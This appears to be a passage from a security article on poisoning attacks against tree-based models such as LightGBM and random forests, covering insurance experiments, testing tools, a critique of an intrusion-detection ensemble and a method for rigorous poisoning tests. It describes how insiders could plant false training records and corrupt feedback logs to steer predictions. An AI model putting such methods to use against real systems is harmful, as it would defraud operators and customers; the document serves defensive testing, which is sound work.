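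Insiders and business partners may have more access than customers. Kühlem and colleagues, most of whom work for the German insurer Debeka, give brokers and local branches as examples. A broker could enter false records so that the model later offers certain customers lower premiums, which would bring the broker more sales.

They tested this on a public dataset of health insurance claims, training LightGBM and a neural network on 11,123 rows to predict the amount a customer would claim. Each false record gave a low claim to a customer with a particular disease, city and job, such as an accountant in York with heart disease. One such record, or 0.009% of the training data, halved both models' predictions for a customer with exactly the same details. Adding a few records also lowered predictions for other customers with the same disease, city and job. The models' overall error hardly changed,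 so routine accuracy checks would not have revealed the attack.

The same method largely failed on a car insurance fraud dataset with 12,335 training rows. Attackers usually had to add more than 200 identical false copies of a record to change the prediction for it. When they varied the other details to make the false records less conspicuous, even 1,000 barely affected LightGBM.

Both models used LightGBM, so its lack of gradients can't explain the difference. Kühlem and colleagues suggest that the data, the complexity of the models and the emphasis on catching fraud all played a part. Two settings seem to have made the fraud model harder to poison. Each of its leaves needed at least 170 rows, compared with 27 for the health model, and each fraudulent row counted about 60 times as much as a legitimate one, so a false record labelled "legitimate" had little weight. The fraud model became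 much easier to poison when the researchers allowed it more trees and many more leaves, with as few as 20 rows per leaf.

Ordinary data preparation can also hinder an attacker. Removing duplicates would have eliminated the identical copies, and an attacker who doesn't know which columns the operator drops may build a pattern that disappears before training. Kühlem and colleagues think the biggest obstacle is getting false records into the training data at all. They add that an operator could drop features that attackers can easily control and that contribute little to accuracy.

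### What guidance and testing tools cover

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. None of these depends on whether the target is a tree or a neural network, so its descriptions of label flipping, targeted poisoning and backdoors apply to tree models as well. The taxonomy can help the operator of a forest list the relevant threats, but not decide which attack to run, how many trials to use, or how to interpret a failed attack.

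Testing software covers evasion of trees better than poisoning. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library, accepts scikit-learn forests as well as XGBoost and LightGBM models. Its releases up to 2025 included several evasion attacks that work on these models, one written specifically for decision trees. Its basic backdoor tool adds a trigger to training data and works for any learner, but its optimised poisoning attacks, such as gradient matching, are written for neural networks or support vector machines. Calzavara and colleagues published the code for Timber separately.

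An operator who runs only the standard tools may find that the strongest poisoning attacks don't apply to a tree-based model. The correct entry in the security report is then "not tested", though the operator could easily write "no vulnerability found" by mistake.

### An ensemble that relies on trees

Some designs treat the lack of gradients as a defence. In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) add XGBoost and LightGBM to an existing intrusion detection system made up of a forest, a support vector machine, logistic regression and a neural network. They argue that the trees' piecewise-constant predictions make them opaque to gradient-based attackers. The system rejects unusual inputs, smooths the rest and then takes a vote of the six models.

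They tested the defence against two evasion attacks, one that used the neural network's gradients and one that used ZOO on the forest. These attacks are the least likely to expose a weakness in boosted trees. On a dataset of network traffic, the undefended neural network was 72.0% accurate under attack and the full system was 84.5% accurate. But two of the system's own components did better undefended, with the support vector machine at 86.5% and logistic regression at 86.0%.

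The published scores suggest a more serious problem. Recall equals accuracy for every model, which is what happens when scores are averaged over the classes in proportion to their size. On that assumption, the scores of the support vector machine are exactly those of a classifier that assigns every example to the larger class, which makes up 86.5% of the test set. The full system's precision of 0.7458 fits a system that gets no example of the smaller class right and also misclassifies examples of the larger class equal to 2% of the test set:

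$$0.865 \times \frac{0.845}{0.845 + 0.135} = 0.7458.$$

The defended system's F1 score is also consistent with this result. The system either missed every attack or raised an alarm on all normal traffic, depending on which class was smaller. By the same calculation, the undefended neural network correctly classified about 41% of the smaller class and the undefended forest 22%.

Zaman and Shahzad did not test poisoning. The variety of models may help less against it, because all six learn from the same records and false labels reach all of them. The underlying system also adds a new target for poisoning. It keeps a running record of how often each model has been right, and uses this record to choose which model to rely on. An attacker who can corrupt the feedback can change that choice without using gradients or retraining any model. For example, if a model has been right 90 times and wrong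 10 times, adding 100 false errors lowers its apparent success rate from 90% to 45%, and the system will start to rely more on other models.

### What an adequate test would contain

A useful poisoning test starts with the attacker's access. A bank might estimate that a fraud ring could control 200 cards and make 25 payments with each before investigators noticed. The ring could then poison 5,000 rows, or 0.5% of a training set with a million. That is ten times as many as a unanimous vote of 1,001 separately trained models could certify against, so the bank can't rely on proofs alone. The test should let the attacker change only what the ring could change, such as amounts, times and merchants, but not the age of the account.

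The tester then needs attacks that suit both the goal and the learner. To attack availability, the tester should search for poison by retraining the model if it is a forest, and use influence estimates to choose which labels to flip if it consists of boosted trees. For a targeted attack, the tester can insert rows that resemble the target but carry the wrong label. Backdoor tests should use both rare values and natural combinations of values as triggers, and should place them in rows that resemble the inputs the attacker wants misclassified. If an attack estimates gradients from small changes, its failure should not count as evidence of robustness.

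Testers need controls to interpret the results. Comparing the attack with random label flips on the same budget shows how much the choice of rows adds. Leaving the mislabelled rows at their original feature values shows whether moving them did further harm. For a backdoor, the tester should also apply the trigger to inputs of a clean model, because a trigger that fools that model is ordinary evasion.

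The tester must run the poisoned data through the full training process, including duplicate removal, feature selection, class weighting and any defence. The attacker in the test should know about the defence and search for poison that survives it. The tester should use the deployed model's leaf size, depth and number of trees, since the insurance experiments show how much these settings matter. Because trees are unstable, the tester should also repeat the test with several random seeds and samples of the training data, and report the worst results as well as the average.

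Overall accuracy is not enough to measure the damage. A fraud team that can investigate 1% of payments needs to know how much fraud the model still catches at that level. The tester should report errors for each class separately, along with the share of targets and triggered inputs that the model misclassifies. The number of targets matters too. If an attack fails on all of $n$ randomly chosen targets, then with 95% confidence its true success rate is below

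$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

An attack that fails on 20 targets could still have a success rate as high as 14%, while failing on 300 puts the rate below 1%. These limits apply only to the attack tested, and a better one might succeed more often.

The report should therefore also state how many retrainings the search used and how the damage grew with that number. If the damage is still rising when the search ends, the tester stopped too early and the measured damage is too low.
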